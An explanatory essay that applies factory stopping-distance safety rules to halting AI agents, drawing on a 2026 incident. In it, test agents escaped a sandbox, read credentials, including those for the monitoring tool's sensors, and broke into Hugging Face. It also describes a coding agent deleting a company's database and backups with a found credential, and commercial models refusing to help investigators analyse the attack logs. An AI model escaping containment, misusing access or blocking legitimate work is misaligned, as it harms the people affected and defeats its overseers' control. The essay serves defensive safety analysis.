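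Refusing a request has a bigger downside for the user of an agent because it holds up the user's own work. If the bottling plant's agent asks at three in the morning for permission to slow a pump, the technician on duty can't simply ignore it, since the plant might lose the pump if they refuse. The agent may be right, and the technician may have only the agent's account of the sensor data to judge by. A person in that position strengthens the barrier only if they have a second source of information, such as a gauge on the pump, and time to check it.

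Firms can also have a second employee approve large payments, or require staff to confirm an unusual request by calling a number they already know. Each of these checks works better if it is rare, and each slows the work down. In DGUV's survey, two-thirds of respondents named a clear commitment by management as one of the most effective ways to prevent people from defeating safeguards. With agents, that commitment would include accepting that a job sometimes waits until morning so that an employee can confirm a request by phone.

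## Can fast detection and stopping make up for a missing distance?

A light curtain works only because its separation distance gives the press time to stop before a hand arrives. An agent's next target may be a fraction of a second away, so there is no comparable gap to measure. An operator can still estimate how much an agent will do before somebody stops it:

actions before the stop = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

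This formula is only an illustration by analogy with the factory rule, not an established standard.

### The rate at Hugging Face

During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents took an action about every 22 seconds on average. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is about 163 actions an hour over just under 108 hours.

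The agents were much more active than average on one day. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they took 1,135 actions on 10 July, when they were mostly exploring, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they got into Hugging Face's production systems. Their hourly rate rose from 47 actions to 320.

| Total delay | Actions at the average rate | Actions at the rate of 11 July |
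|---|---|---|
| One minute | about 3 | about 5 |
| One hour | 163 | 320 |
| One day | about 3,900 | about 7,700 |

A safety engineer would use the right-hand column, because a safeguard has to work even when the approach is fast. But a person can only walk so fast, while the speed of a group of agents depends partly on how many are running. METR counted about 700 in the attack, and several thousand could presumably have acted faster.

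Most of these actions did no harm. Hugging Face said that most of them failed and "went nowhere", though together they gradually opened a route (Fortune, 2026). The agents also ran every destructive cloud command as a simulation. The formula therefore measures the agents' opportunities to do damage, and the time they took to succeed is a better guide to how much delay is tolerable. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A response within an hour would have interrupted them near the start, but a day would have been too long to prevent that access.

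### Six weeks of warnings

The actual response took much longer than a day. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop the run |
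| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Testing continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
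| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies made the link |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Detection had worked, and the responders had connected the scanning with the message board, but they decided to let the run continue. The factory formula hardly needs a term for such a decision, because a press stops for a loose sleeve just as it does for a hand. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack things, so a network scan may look like part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

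Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough either. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, the agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the tests restarting. A worker can restart a press after clearing a jam because the cause of the stop is gone. OpenAI's agents still had reasons to look for new flaws after the known ones were fixed.

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the response. At the average rate from Hugging Face, agents would take about 900 actions in that time. During the delay, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. Unlike a robot, which cannot get the password for its light curtain, the agents read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, according to Axios.

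Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems produced signals, noze reports, but the company didn't raise the alerts' severity as it should have, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Much of the attack also fell on a weekend. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure.

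Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also says that the analysis was unexpectedly delayed when staff gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then used an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

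Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Institute for Security and Technology) that AI developers locked their systems down quickly after the summer's escapes, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and people can't contain or control what they can't see. OpenAI's dates support this for 8 to 19 July, when agents were on the internet without OpenAI's knowledge, but less well for May and June, when employees saw the signs. Even if Verma's argument covers employees who saw a network scan but failed to recognise a loss of control, better sensors would not have solved the problem on 27 June. A rule requiring the responders to stop the run would have ended it.

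OpenAI has since adopted something close to such a rule. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, responders needed a reason to stop it. At the July rates, agents could still take 163 to 320 actions in an hour, plus any they take before the monitor flags a problem.

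OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which examines the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had already studied, and the test doesn't show how often the monitoring would raise false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would have 100 false alarms to check each day, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the checks would take five hours. Too many false alarms would give staff a reason to bypass the monitor, as an oversized detection zone gives factory workers a reason to bypass a camera.

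A faster response is possible. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident a week earlier, so the institute's staff had good reason to take such signs seriously. The hour also excludes the time the agents had been active before detection.

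### Copying a model's weights

The formula fits best where the harm takes a predictable time, as copying a model's weights does. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a complete copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, and copying one terabyte at 10 megabits a second takes just over nine days.

Here the file's size corresponds to the distance, and the connection's speed to the speed of the approaching hand. A developer can find the fastest connection it can allow by dividing the file's size by the total time it takes to detect, decide and stop. If that takes an hour, a one-terabyte file can't be copied in full over a connection slower than 2.2 gigabits a second. If it takes a day, the limit falls to about 93 megabits a second.

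OpenAI's response in July would have been too slow even for the nine-day example. The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and the first stop came 11.7 days later, on 19 July. They were looking for test answers, but if they had had access to a terabyte of weights and a steady connection at 10 megabits a second, they could have finished copying the weights two days before the stop.

The same connection gives almost no protection to smaller things. The table includes two private files that the agents took from Hugging Face.

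| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| Larger private file | 731 megabytes | about 10 minutes |
| Smaller private archive | 16 megabytes | 13 seconds |
| A password or key | under 1 kilobyte | under a thousandth of a second |

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights, for this reason. According to CoSAI, Anthropic's published goals have since included allowlists for outgoing traffic, which control where data goes rather than how fast. OpenAI says it now monitors approved connections for unusual volumes of data and for signs of theft. This monitoring shortens detection time but doesn't slow the copying, so it still depends on someone responding.

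A limit of ten megabits a second is practical because most of a model's ordinary output is text, and that speed carries more than a million characters each second. The limit has to apply to all exits combined, since ten connections at that speed would move the terabyte in less than a day. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the nine days to a little over two but usually make the model somewhat worse. The agents must also be unable to open new exits. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents set up public network entry points in its cloud, which may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet.

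### When one action is enough

In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS ran into a permissions error. According to Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, the agent found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and then the backups, all in nine seconds. At 163 actions an hour, the formula gives 0.4 actions for a nine-second delay. That figure is useless here, because one or two commands did all the damage, too fast for a person to step in.

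For harm of this kind, a faster stop lowers the probability but doesn't limit the damage. Suppose one action in 10,000 is catastrophic and the agent acts at the average rate. The chance of at least one catastrophe before the stop is about 32% with a delay of a day, 1.6% with a delay of an hour and 0.03% with a delay of a minute. These figures assume that the bad action is equally likely at any moment, but an agent that has just found a powerful credential may use it next.

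Stopping an agent also doesn't take back what it has released. On 11 July, agents first obtained secret data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC. By 05:04 they had posted production credentials on the message board, where other agents could read them. A one-hour response would have come too late to keep those credentials secret. It would still have helped, because the agents did not run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, more than 11 hours later. But somebody would have had to cancel the credentials too, because any agent that had read them could keep using them. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was even harder to recall, because other people's computers had already run it.

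### Ways to restore a margin

If people can't respond faster, an operator can slow the agents down. If a gateway allows ten consequential actions an hour, agents can take at most 240 during a day's delay, compared with about 3,900 actions of all kinds at the Hugging Face rate. The cap has to cover all the agents together, since 700 agents each allowed ten actions an hour could still take 7,000. Rate limits suit actions such as refunds or emails, where the damage adds up gradually. They wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the deletion would have fitted within almost any limit.

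A delay before irreversible actions handles that case better. If the database provider had held each deletion for 24 hours, PocketOS would have had a day to cancel it. This works only if a person receives a notice and the agent can't suppress the notice or shorten the wait. Backups under a separate credential would have protected the company without any wait. Delays also hold up correct actions. If a bottling plant's payments are held for a day, its new bearing arrives a day later.

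Automatic suspension avoids the delay while a person decides whether to stop an agent. CoSAI recommends "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when its access pattern looks abnormal, before it can use a stolen credential elsewhere. Of these measures, this is the closest to a light curtain, because the system stops first and people work out the reason afterwards. A mistaken suspension does fairly little harm if the agent can resume where it left off, though an agent suspended halfway through updating a database may leave the database unusable until the update resumes. OpenAI is working on a related mechanism that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond quickly.

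Such a system needs a signal as clear as an interrupted beam. A blocked attempt to leave the sandbox is a good candidate, and CoSAI wants barriers to raise an alarm whenever they block something and to store the record where the agent can't alter it. OpenAI's network controls blocked the agent that had taken over its virtual machine on 9 July. If OpenAI had then suspended every run in the test, it might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which began more than a day later. Ordinary programs also try to make connections that a sandbox forbids, for instance to check for updates, so stopping the agent at every blocked connection would interrupt a lot of harmless work. A blocked connection is much less likely to be harmless when the agent has just taken over its virtual machine.

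The stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which a military operator withdraws a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent to which the system had delegated work keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The article calls for defence programmes to demonstrate under stress that they can revoke authority across all such processes, and to confirm the result from independent records.

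OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the related family of models. It then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. Other operators could measure how long a full stop takes, much as factories measure the stopping time of a press. They could start a group of harmless agents, let them delegate work, order a stop and measure the time from the order to the last action.
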